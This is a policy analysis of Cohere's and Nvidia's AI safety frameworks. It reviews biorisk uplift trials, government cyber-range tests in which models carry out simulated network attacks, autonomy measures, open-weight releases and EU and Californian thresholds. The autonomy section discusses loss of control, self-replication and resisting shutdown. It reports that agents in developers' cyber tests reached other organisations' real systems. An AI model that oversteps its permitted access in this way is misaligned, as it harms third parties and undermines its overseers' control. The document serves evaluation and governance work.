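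This problem will recur, because laboratory trials are slow. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to the METR post, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The post proposes a series of shared trials, perhaps two a year, to check how well the faster tests that companies run before each release predict practical risk. Companies could pool the costs. A developer with a small safety budget could therefore base its policy on trials run by others, as long as it also tested how its own models compared with the ones in those trials.

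The trial also leaves open how much AI helps people who already know some biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields may use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Both groups start with a better chance of success than novices, so the same proportional uplift would add more to the danger. For example, if a model multiplied everyone's chance by 1.4, a novice's chance would rise from 5% to 7%, while a trained person's would rise from 40% to 56%.

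There are far fewer trained people than novices, and hardly any of the trained people want to kill anyone. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the rarity of biological attacks partly to how few people have both the motive and the skill. AI could increase that number by giving motivated people more skill, but a trial can measure only the skill. The number of people with the motive has to be estimated from other evidence and is at least as uncertain.

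In its post, METR calls for piloting trials with expert teams now. It says these will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research with possible military uses needs closer supervision.

### What developers concluded from other evidence

Some of the largest developers were more worried than the laboratory trial might suggest. Hindustan Times reported that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. They relied largely on written tests. A developer could cite the scores as evidence of low risk until models outscored experts. However, the higher scores did not prove that anyone could make a weapon.

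Written tests continue to show much larger effects than the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study with eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. On one well-known set of virology questions, Hindustan Times reports that experts scored 22% on average and novices with AI 28%. The latest models scored 55 to 61% on their own. The novices beat the experts but got much less out of the models than the models could provide, which fits the difficulties Hong and colleagues saw in the laboratory.

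Anthropic has also tested more skilled people. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that PhD-level biologists using AI scored 0.64 on planning tasks, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. This is significant uplift for the group that the laboratory trial left out, but only in planning, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

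Amazon's work is closer to an independent check on the planning studies, because its researchers published a detailed method that others could repeat. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with limited scientific training to plan attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. One group used only a search engine, another had a model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

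With this design, Gupta and colleagues could test separately whether a model helps someone write a plan from scratch and whether it helps someone improve a plan they already have. The specialists sometimes rated the model-assisted plans as equal to instruction from an expert, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons and found none for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

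Given this finding, developers who focus on biology cannot assume that a model helps most in that domain. The finding is also awkward for Cohere, which had set radiological weapons aside, because the study that compared all four domains found uplift in that one. However, the study assessed plans on paper and tested the model before release, and Amazon used the results to decide on safeguards. It therefore does not show that people can get the same help from a released product.

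The laboratory trial and the developers' precautions can both be justified because they address different questions. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI measurably increased novices' success, while the developers took precautions because they decided they could not confidently rule out their models helping someone.

For biology, Cohere's description of the research is no longer accurate. Good studies have compared AI with the internet, and at least one large trial has tested more than access to information. But Cohere would still be right to call the evidence incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI may give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, and that larger studies are needed to confirm this. Transparency is also uneven. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no developer's model report met a standard set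 of criteria for describing chemical and biological tests.

### Simulated cyberattacks

Cyber offence is easier to test from beginning to end because the whole attack happens on computers. A model can carry out the steps itself, so researchers do not have to guess whether good advice would lead to a successful attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely.

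One range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

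AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range focused on the technology that controls industrial equipment.

| Model | Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | Complete attacks on "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
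| Claude Mythos Preview, April results | 3 of 10 (30%) | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May results | 6 of 10 (60%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| GPT-5.5, May results | 3 of 10 (30%) | None reported |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A score of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the apparent doubling between the two versions of Mythos could be partly luck. That models can now complete attacks none had completed before is more certain. An attacker may not need a high success rate, since software can try again with little effort.

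Models have also improved on shorter tasks. No model could solve the expert-level problems in AISI's set of hacking challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend.

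The doubling time is given to a decimal place, but it is not known that precisely. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tasks are now too easy to measure the best models accurately.

The ranges are also easier than many real networks. AISI gave the models access to each network at the start, no defenders were watching, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended systems once it has access, but says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

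Sceptics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but it gives little reason to doubt its cyber abilities, because it means that two companies had models with similar skills within weeks of each other.

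AISI's tests have no group of people using only the internet, so they do not measure uplift the way Hong and colleagues did. That comparison matters less here, because a user does not need to understand each step when a model does the whole job, whereas someone with a search engine would have to learn the techniques and apply them for many hours.

Cohere's charge of immaturity no longer applies to research on cyber offence. Researchers outside the companies have measured models' offensive ability directly, repeated the tests with several models and published the completion rates. By Cohere's own standard of evidence, a framework for models this skilled should cover large cyberattacks. It is still unknown how often such attacks would succeed against defended networks, and AISI is building harder test ranges to find out.

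### Autonomy

Cohere also set aside autonomy and self-replication, where the concern is losing control of a model rather than a model helping criminals. Tests can now measure some of the abilities these would require. The cyber ranges require a model to plan and carry out a long series of actions without help. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

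Neither measure shows that a model would escape human control. A model that can work alone for many hours may still stop when its operator tells it to. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack the test networks, so completing a range shows skill at attacking networks under instruction, but not whether the model would copy itself to another computer or resist being shut down.

Unplanned incidents have made the concern less theoretical. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in their cyber tests had reached other organisations' real systems. A developer can observe and investigate such failures without settling whether a future model might deliberately evade control. These incidents are also a practical reason to limit a model's network access during tests, since an evaluation meant to measure danger can itself cause harm.

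The evidence on autonomy is therefore the closest of the three to Cohere's description. Researchers can measure, with some uncertainty, how long models work without help, so Cohere can no longer treat that ability as unmeasurable. But researchers have much less evidence for estimating how the ability could lead to a catastrophic loss of control, and Cohere can fairly say that no established test gives the probability of that outcome.

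## How capable Cohere's and Nvidia's models are and who can use them

A company's framework only has to cover the risks of its own models. If no Cohere model could help anyone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, Cohere would lose little by leaving those risks out. Whether its models could help depends on what they can do and who can use them. Cohere released its strongest model, Command A+, on 20 May 2026, and Nvidia released its strongest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on 4 June. Both are well behind the leading models, and anyone can download them.

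### General ability

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. It revises the tests from time to time, so a score means little without the version it comes from. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 on 16 June, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 61 to 56, although the model had not changed. Command A+ and Nemotron 3 Ultra both came out shortly before that date, so their launch scores can be compared:

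| Model | Developer | Weights | Score before 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed | 61 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Open | 53.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | Open | 47.7 |
| Command A+ | Cohere | Open | 37 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | Open | 36 |

The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* gives the figure for Opus 4.8, then the strongest closed model. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Nvidia's model first among American open-weight models but behind the best Chinese ones. *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Cohere's model level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

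The gap looks larger on version 5.0.1, which was current in November. Command A+ scores 6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere*, and Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 12, according to Artificial Analysis' page on that model. The median for open-weight models of similar size is 23. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* gives a score of 44 for a closed model that Anthropic has since replaced. That score may come from a slightly different version, so it shows only roughly how far the two models trail the best closed models.

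The scores fell because the tests became harder. One of them, AA-Briefcase, consists of long office projects and makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis ranks models on it with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, and converts each rating into a score between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the formula:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

A low score on this index does not show that a model is harmless. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its medium reasoning setting, has a rating of 1000 by definition, so it scores only 0.25. But GPT-5.5 is one of the models that have completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, though perhaps at a different setting.

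Both companies' models are large but use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text they process. This makes them cheaper to run, and so easier for outsiders to use. Artificial Analysis' *Command A+* lists 218 billion parameters for Cohere's model, with 25 billion active at a time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion, with 55 billion active.

General estimates of how far open models trail closed ones usually track the best open models, so they do not apply to Cohere's or Nvidia's. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader on the index, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Cohere's and Nvidia's models were much further behind.

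### From general ability to dangerous ability

None of the nine tests in the index measures how well a model can help with CBRN weapons or attack networks, so the general scores are only indirect evidence of how dangerous these models might be. Neither Cohere's launch announcement for Command A+ nor the main benchmark table in Nvidia's model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller model it released in August, includes results from such tests.

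The first model to finish AISI's corporate network attack was among the most capable in the world, so Command A+, which is far behind, would probably struggle with it. In biology, even the leading models of mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. If Command A+ is no better at biology than those models were, Cohere can take some reassurance from the trial, though its small numbers make the result uncertain.

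With little effort, Cohere could give Command A+ the same written biology tests that researchers gave the models in the trial, and publish the comparison. This would show whether the trial's result is relevant to Command A+ at all, although it would not measure uplift directly.

One general test already gives a hint. Command A+ answered only 9% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but it had the best record of any model for not making up answers. Of the 91 questions in every 100 that it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to about 14%, or 13 questions, and mostly declined the rest. Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones gives its overall score:

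9 − 13 = −4

This profile suits a business that worries about false output. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would get few facts from such a model, but might also get less of the plausible wrong advice that hindered novices in the trial. The questions cover general knowledge, however, so the model could do better or worse on laboratory biology.

General scores alone are not a reliable measure of what a model can do, because a developer can train a mediocre model to be good at one thing. Nvidia's training data for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning includes material on malicious code, and Nvidia recommends Nemotron 3 Ultra for IT security, among other uses. Training a model to defend networks may also make it better at attacking them.

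One of Peppin and colleagues' conditions for considering a language model low-risk was that it lacked specialised biological data or abilities. Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) lists science among the fields that the training data cover. Cohere filtered the data for "toxic, harmful or otherwise unsuitable content" but does not say whether this removed research on dangerous pathogens, so the summary does not show that Command A+ meets this condition.

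The models are still behind, but they are also improving quickly. Terminal-Bench Hard tests whether a model can complete difficult tasks by typing commands into a computer. Cohere's score rose from 3% for the previous generation to 25% for Command A+, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations*. Nvidia reports a similar jump on a related test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 8% for Nemotron 3 Nano to 25% for the same-sized Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

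Command-line skill is useful both for repairing software and for breaking into it, but under Cohere's release rule a rise from 3% to 25% counts only as an improvement.

A model's abilities can also grow after its release. Infobae's *Nvidia lanzará en 2027 Nemotron 4, una IA de código abierto* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that partners such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft improved the accuracy of earlier Nemotron models by up to 60% by retraining them on their own data. That figure is a best case, but malicious users could also improve a model by retraining it. Testing an open-weight model only as released could therefore underestimate what a skilled group could eventually do with it.

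A good test of dangerous abilities would therefore cover the model as released, the model with its refusals removed, and the model after some retraining on relevant data. For cyber offence, developers can run shorter hacking challenges before paying for a full simulated network. For biology, they can start with written tests and run trials with people only if the scores are high. Without such results, outsiders can say that Command A+ and Nemotron 3 Ultra are probably less dangerous than the leading models, but they can't say how dangerous the two models are.

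### Who can use Command A+

In its February 2025 framework, Cohere rated malware and child sexual abuse material as unlikely "in enterprise contexts", largely because employers control how staff use internal systems. Fifteen months later, Cohere (2026) published the weights of Command A+ under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially. Cohere advertises the model as having "no licensing restrictions".

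People can now use the same model in three ways, with very different controls:

| | Cohere's API | Private deployment by a business | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can monitor prompts | Cohere | The business | The downloader |
| Who can cut off a user | Cohere | The business | Nobody outside |
| Rules on use | Cohere's terms | The employer's rules | The law and the open licence |

Cohere's low ratings make the most sense for the middle column, where an employer can read the logs. Someone who downloads the weights has no employer watching and no account that Cohere can close, and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

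Hardware is a modest obstacle to using Command A+, which can run on as few as two of Nvidia's H100 processors or one of its newer B200s. Few people own such equipment, but many companies rent it out. Cohere designed the model to work on fully isolated networks, so it can run without an internet connection. This helps government agencies protect secret data, but it would also shield a criminal from monitoring.

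Cohere's principle is to assess risks in context, so it should treat the publication of its model weights as a new setting. It already accepts in its framework that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. An open download has fewer controls than a chatbot, whose operator can see conversations and suspend accounts. But Cohere does not seem to have revised its framework since publishing the weights.

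Cohere has a reasonable defence, because it still sells mainly to organisations and offers them private deployment alongside its API. In its summary for the EU, it says that customers mostly run its models in their own or third-party environments. The harm table may still fairly describe the likely risks for these customers. But we can't infer what an unsupervised downloader might do from the number of well-supervised customers.

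A stronger argument is that publishing Command A+ adds little to what a malicious user can already do. Someone looking for an open model to help with an attack could download Kimi K2.6, which scored 17 points higher on the index at the time. The argument holds unless Command A+ is unusually good at some dangerous task or easier to run at a useful quality. A weaker model may also fail at the later steps of an attack, where mistakes matter most.

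This argument compares each model with others already available, and that baseline rises as models improve, which leads to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Every developer behind the leaders can make the same argument, and the leading open models will keep improving. Under this argument, misuse would be unlikely because the model is weak, whereas Cohere's framework considers it unlikely because employers supervise the model. Cohere would then need evidence of what the model can and cannot do, which its framework does not require for CBRN weapons.

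Open weights have one clear safety benefit, because outsiders can run such tests without Cohere's permission. They can also examine the model's internal activity, as Karvonen and Marks did to reduce hiring bias in other models. But if researchers find a dangerous ability after release, Cohere can correct the next version but cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

The release may also change the severity of ordinary harms. Cohere designed Command A+ for what it calls "sovereign critical infrastructure", and its intended customers include governments and regulated industries. Cohere's framework states that the severity of insecure code depends on where a company uses it. A flaw in software that controls a power station could do far more damage than the same flaw in an internal reporting tool. For such customers, insecure code could lead to severe harm even if the model is no good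 at offensive hacking.

### Nvidia's open frontier models

Nvidia releases even more than Cohere. It published Nemotron 3 Ultra's weights, training data, training recipes and reinforcement learning environments, as the newsletter article *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* describes. The licence, OpenMDW, allows commercial use. Outsiders can learn more about how Nvidia made the model than they could from the weights alone, and can adapt Nvidia's methods for other models.

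The smallest models need little equipment. Nvidia gives instructions for running a compressed version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers. Lightning correctly answered 77% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. A person can now run a fairly knowledgeable science model at home without any developer's supervision, though this score does not show that the model could guide laboratory work.

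Nvidia's framework has stricter rules for frontier models, but Nvidia was not developing any when Simkin and colleagues described the framework. Later, on 16 March 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI developers who would work together on "open, frontier-level foundation models". The first members were Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab.

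Nvidia and Mistral AI agreed to build the first base model together, with other members contributing data, tests and expertise to its later training. Nvidia said the model would be the basis of its Nemotron 4 family. In August, Reuters repeated a report by The Information that the largest Nemotron 4 would have at least one trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia did not confirm the figure, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models*. In the same article, Kari Briski, a vice president at Nvidia, said that every company and country needed "accessible frontier open models".

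Nvidia plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027, followed by the larger Ultra and the cheaper Lightning. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* reports that Nvidia promises "frontier accuracy for agentic tasks", but nobody outside the company can test that until the model is out. Nvidia's most specific claim, that Super generates text up to five times faster than comparable models, doesn't show what the model can do.

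According to Infobae, Nvidia has committed more than 100 billion dollars over the next five years to data-centre and cloud capacity for its own use, increasingly to train open models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to publish weights, since people who run open models need processors and Nvidia sells them. Its internal ethics committee would therefore be deciding on releases that help sell the company's main product, although this does not make its safety judgements wrong.

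Nvidia's old statement that it was not developing frontier models is no longer a reliable guide to its intentions, but it is less clear that the stricter rules now apply. Nvidia's framework defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, while Nvidia seems to use "frontier" more broadly in its announcements. It already credits Nemotron 3 Ultra with "frontier-level reasoning", though the model was 13 points behind Opus 4.8 at launch. Nvidia could therefore market Nemotron 4 as a frontier model without having to treat it as one under the framework.

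Mistral AI also signed the Seoul commitments, as did Naver, which Tom's Hardware lists among the partners on Nemotron 4 Super. Nvidia's March announcement did not settle whose framework would govern the shared base model or who could stop its release. The strictest partner's policy will matter only if it is applied before the weights are public.

Alongside Nemotron 4, Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for assessing AI models. According to Tom's Hardware, it covers areas such as sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users), code security and harmful behaviours. The first two are ordinary product harms. A public set of tests is still an improvement on the framework's list of benchmarks, which someone would have to adapt. Nvidia could use Model Risk Bench to publish results for CBRN and cyber risks before releasing Nemotron 4.

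### Whether EU and Californian rules apply

The EU and California both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to help decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that level as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

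A common estimate for language models is about six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 3 billion active parameters, on more than 20 trillion tokens. This gives at least 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 operations, far below both thresholds unless later training added an enormous amount. For the two larger models, the formula shows how much training text would be needed to reach each threshold:

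| | Command A+ | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 25 billion | 55 billion |
| Tokens needed for the EU's 10^25 | 67 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Tokens needed for California's 10^26 | 667 trillion | 303 trillion |
| Above the EU threshold? | Undetermined, probably not | Undetermined, possibly close |
| Above the Californian threshold? | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Developer's revenue above $500 million? | Undetermined | Yes |

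If Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on only as much text as Lightning, the first stage of training alone would have taken about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, two-thirds of the EU threshold. To reach the threshold in that stage, Ultra would need about 1.5 times as much text as Lightning, and Command A+ would need more than three times as much. The EU's disclosure form would not always show whether a model was trained on that much text, because developers report the amount as a range and the highest range is "more than 10 trillion tokens".

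Cohere filed that form, through a German subsidiary, because the AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to summarise their training data. Neither filing the form nor signing the EU's Code of Practice means that Command A+ poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Cohere but not Nvidia. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so Cohere's signature does not by itself oblige it to test Command A+ for help with CBRN weapons.

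California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework only if it also has revenue above 500 million dollars a year. Nvidia easily exceeds that limit, while Cohere's revenue would matter only if it also trained a model above the compute threshold. Both companies published their frameworks before SB 53 became law, and neither seems to have issued a new version since. The Act very probably did not require one for Command A+ or Nemotron 3 Ultra.

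This is partly by design, because legislators narrowed the bill to exclude models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue limit from 100 million dollars, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They did not exempt open weights. The bill counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it, so publishing the weights of a model above the threshold would trigger the same duties as selling access to it.

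Nemotron 4 could pass the EU's training-compute threshold without passing California's. If its largest version had one trillion parameters, with a tenth of them active as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold but less than a fifth of California's. Nvidia would then have to assess and mitigate systemic risks under EU law, even if it did not consider Nemotron 4 a frontier model under its own framework.

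## Does including ordinary harms weaken commitments on catastrophic risk?

Nvidia plans to release more capable models in 2027, so its promises about weapons and cyberattacks may soon matter more. Nvidia may have weakened those promises by covering discrimination in the same document. Cohere made no promises about weapons, and the many ordinary harms its framework covers may have made that omission easier to overlook.

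A broad framework could weaken a company's commitments on catastrophic risk in three ways. The company could get credit for keeping its Seoul promise with a document that has no catastrophic thresholds. Its staff could prioritize common harms over rare ones. Or it could spend its money on whatever is easiest to measure.

### Credit for publishing a framework

Showing that the first kind of dilution happens would require evidence that governments, customers or assessors accept such a document as a kept promise and then put less pressure on the company. There is some evidence of acceptance. METR counts Cohere and Nvidia among the twelve companies with a published policy, although it notes that neither focuses solely on catastrophic risk. The Frontier Model Forum writes that more than a dozen firms published frameworks after signing the Seoul commitments, but it doesn't distinguish frameworks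 that have thresholds from those that don't. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone eased the pressure on either company as a result.

According to METR's comparison, both companies with broad policies lack capability thresholds, compared with only one of the other ten. If three of the twelve policies were picked at random, both broad ones would be among them about one time in 22. But two companies are too few to show that breadth caused the omission. Little interest in catastrophic risk might lead a company both to write about other harms and to leave out thresholds.

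Naver, the third company without capability thresholds, is a counterexample because its threat models include no ordinary harms. METR lists them as loss of control and misuse such as making biochemical weapons.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may work better as tools for a company's internal improvement. If they are right, outsiders should be wary of assuming that any of the twelve companies has kept its promise because it published a framework, including the companies whose frameworks cover only catastrophic risks.

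### Frequent harms ahead of rare ones

The best evidence of the second kind of dilution would be a record of a decision, such as a company postponing a biological test because a bias problem had scored higher. Neither Cohere nor Nvidia seems to have published one. Their texts show only that this dilution could happen, since Cohere concentrates on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring" and Nvidia's formula limits any very improbable hazard to 16 points out of 64.

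The fault lies in how the companies compare harms, more than in their decision to put them on one list. Suppose that a common fault kills one person in each of 20 accidents a year, while a rare hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. The expected deaths per year are:

- common fault: 20 × 1 = 20
- rare hazard: 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100

A company that ranked hazards by expected deaths would put the rare hazard first. Nvidia's engineers would give the common fault the highest frequency value and the rare hazard the lowest, and they would have nowhere to enter the rare hazard's million deaths.

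However, expected deaths would be an unreliable basis for a policy. If the chance of the rare hazard were 1 in 100,000, the expected deaths would fall to 10 and the order would reverse. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic that precisely. A company can avoid this problem by using a capability threshold, where it decides in advance what to do if a model can give a certain kind of help, without calculating how often someone will ask for it.

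### Where staff and money go

To test the third kind of dilution, outsiders would need to know how much each company spends on each risk, ideally before and after it adopted its framework. Neither company seems to publish this. There are general reasons to expect an effect. Companies use risk rankings to allocate resources, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that planning, the stage at which a company sets its scope, determines which impacts the company emphasises and which tools it uses.

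Cohere says its customers' priorities inform its three goals for reducing harm: preventing harmful output in the languages its customers use, making models follow the limits that customers set, and minimising over-refusal (declining safe requests). Over-refusal can also be unfair. For example, a model that refuses to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones puts some applicants at a disadvantage.

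These are sensible goals for a supplier, but customers are unlikely to demand tests of whether a model could help people misuse pathogens. A bank that buys a model to search its records would suffer only a tiny share of the harm from a pandemic. A company that lets customers set its priorities will tend to neglect harms that fall mainly on other people.

Cutting the work on ordinary harms might not free much money. A paired-résumé test is cheap compared with a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues. Work on ordinary risks is more likely to compete with work on catastrophic risks for the time of skilled testers and senior managers.

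### Proportionality

The most common argument for covering ordinary harms is that a company should match its efforts to the harm it is likely to cause. Cohere makes this argument about its business customers, and Simkin and colleagues call Nvidia's approach "structured and proportionate".

Likely harm depends on severity as well as frequency, though, so proportionality is also a reason to plan for some improbable catastrophes.

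Microsoft also appeals to proportionality, but uses it to keep most ordinary harms out of its frontier policy. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft first tests its most advanced models for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, that tend to come before dangerous ones. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft tests it more deeply for specific dangers. It repeats the initial tests at least every six months, because better tools and further training can make a model more capable after release. A separate programme covers other risks and less capable models.

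Cohere could use a similar process. A weak model may not justify an expensive trial, but that is not a reason to run no test at all. In Cohere's defence, Microsoft's first step applies to models covered by frontier rules in places such as the EU and California, so it might never apply to a model like Command A+, which is probably below both compute thresholds. The practical difference for such a model could be small, but Microsoft has at least said when it would start assessing a model.

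### Small harms that add up

A more ambitious argument is that ordinary harms could themselves lead to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. The "decisive" route is a single event, such as a takeover by a highly advanced AI system. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse.

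The smaller disruptions on Kasirzadeh's list include disinformation, biased systems, leaks of personal data, mass surveillance and job losses. She argues that these disruptions can reinforce one another. For example, people who have lost trust in public institutions may be more vulnerable to propaganda, and a government weakened by propaganda may respond badly to a cyberattack. If she is right, companies and regulators should not treat social harms and existential risks as entirely separate subjects.

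Kasirzadeh's argument is about what could happen, and she supports it with an analysis of how systems fail rather than measurements of a society approaching collapse. It would also be hard to turn into a company policy, because she doesn't specify how much biased output should stop a release. She mentions what someone would need to consider when setting a critical threshold for social risks, including past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring, but leaves that work to others.

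Responsibility for cumulative harm is also hard to assign to individual developers. If a society becomes fragile once AI causes 100 units of damage, and 50 developers cause three units each, the total is 150. If one developer stops, it is still 147. No company could find the danger by testing its own model or remove it by halting alone. Governments are better placed to monitor this kind of risk because they can look across the whole industry.

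Even at its strongest, Kasirzadeh's argument supports Nvidia's choice more than Cohere's. She adds a second route to catastrophe without denying the first, and the social risks she describes include cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons. Her argument gives Cohere a reason to take discrimination more seriously, but it doesn't justify leaving out biological weapons.

### Controls that serve both purposes

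Some safeguards work against both ordinary and catastrophic harms. Nvidia suggests checking the identity of users who need a lot of output, limiting how often people can send requests, using classifiers to block misuse, and opening access gradually. It also proposes regular emergency drills and, in severe cases, warning other developers through its security bulletins. A company that uses these measures against everyday abuse will have working systems and trained staff if a more dangerous case arises.

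But a company has to design a control for a particular danger. Limits on requests can slow a disinformation campaign that needs thousands of articles, but may not hinder someone who needs 30 good answers about a pathogen. Cohere lets customers choose a "strict" safety mode that it says prohibits profanity, explicit content and violence. A polite question about growing a virus might contain none of these. A developer has to test the shared controls on catastrophic misuse to know whether they work against it.

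Most of these controls also stop working once people download a model, so this argument is weakest for the open-weight models that Cohere and Nvidia release.

### People already harmed

Other critics object that catastrophic risks already get too much attention. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*. Such critics say that speculation about future AI draws attention away from the harm biased or abusive systems are doing to people now, and that this suits technology companies.

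They have a point about whose losses count. A job applicant rejected by a biased model should not have to wait for companies to solve biological security, but a working general policy can protect that applicant too. The argument about companies' interests also applies to Cohere, which benefits commercially from focusing on present harms because its customers worry about them and it avoids paying for tests of catastrophic risk.

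In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the critics' claim in three online experiments. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 and had 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Participants were assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on a different topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. In the third experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

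The headlines about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

There was one hint of distraction in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple comparisons, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, which was larger, there was a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction.

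The experiment is good evidence against the claim that reading about catastrophe makes the public stop caring about bias. It is weak evidence about Cohere and Nvidia, because the worry about their frameworks is that attention to bias could displace attention to catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi also had one group read about immediate risks, but their published estimates of distraction are for the headlines about existential risk.

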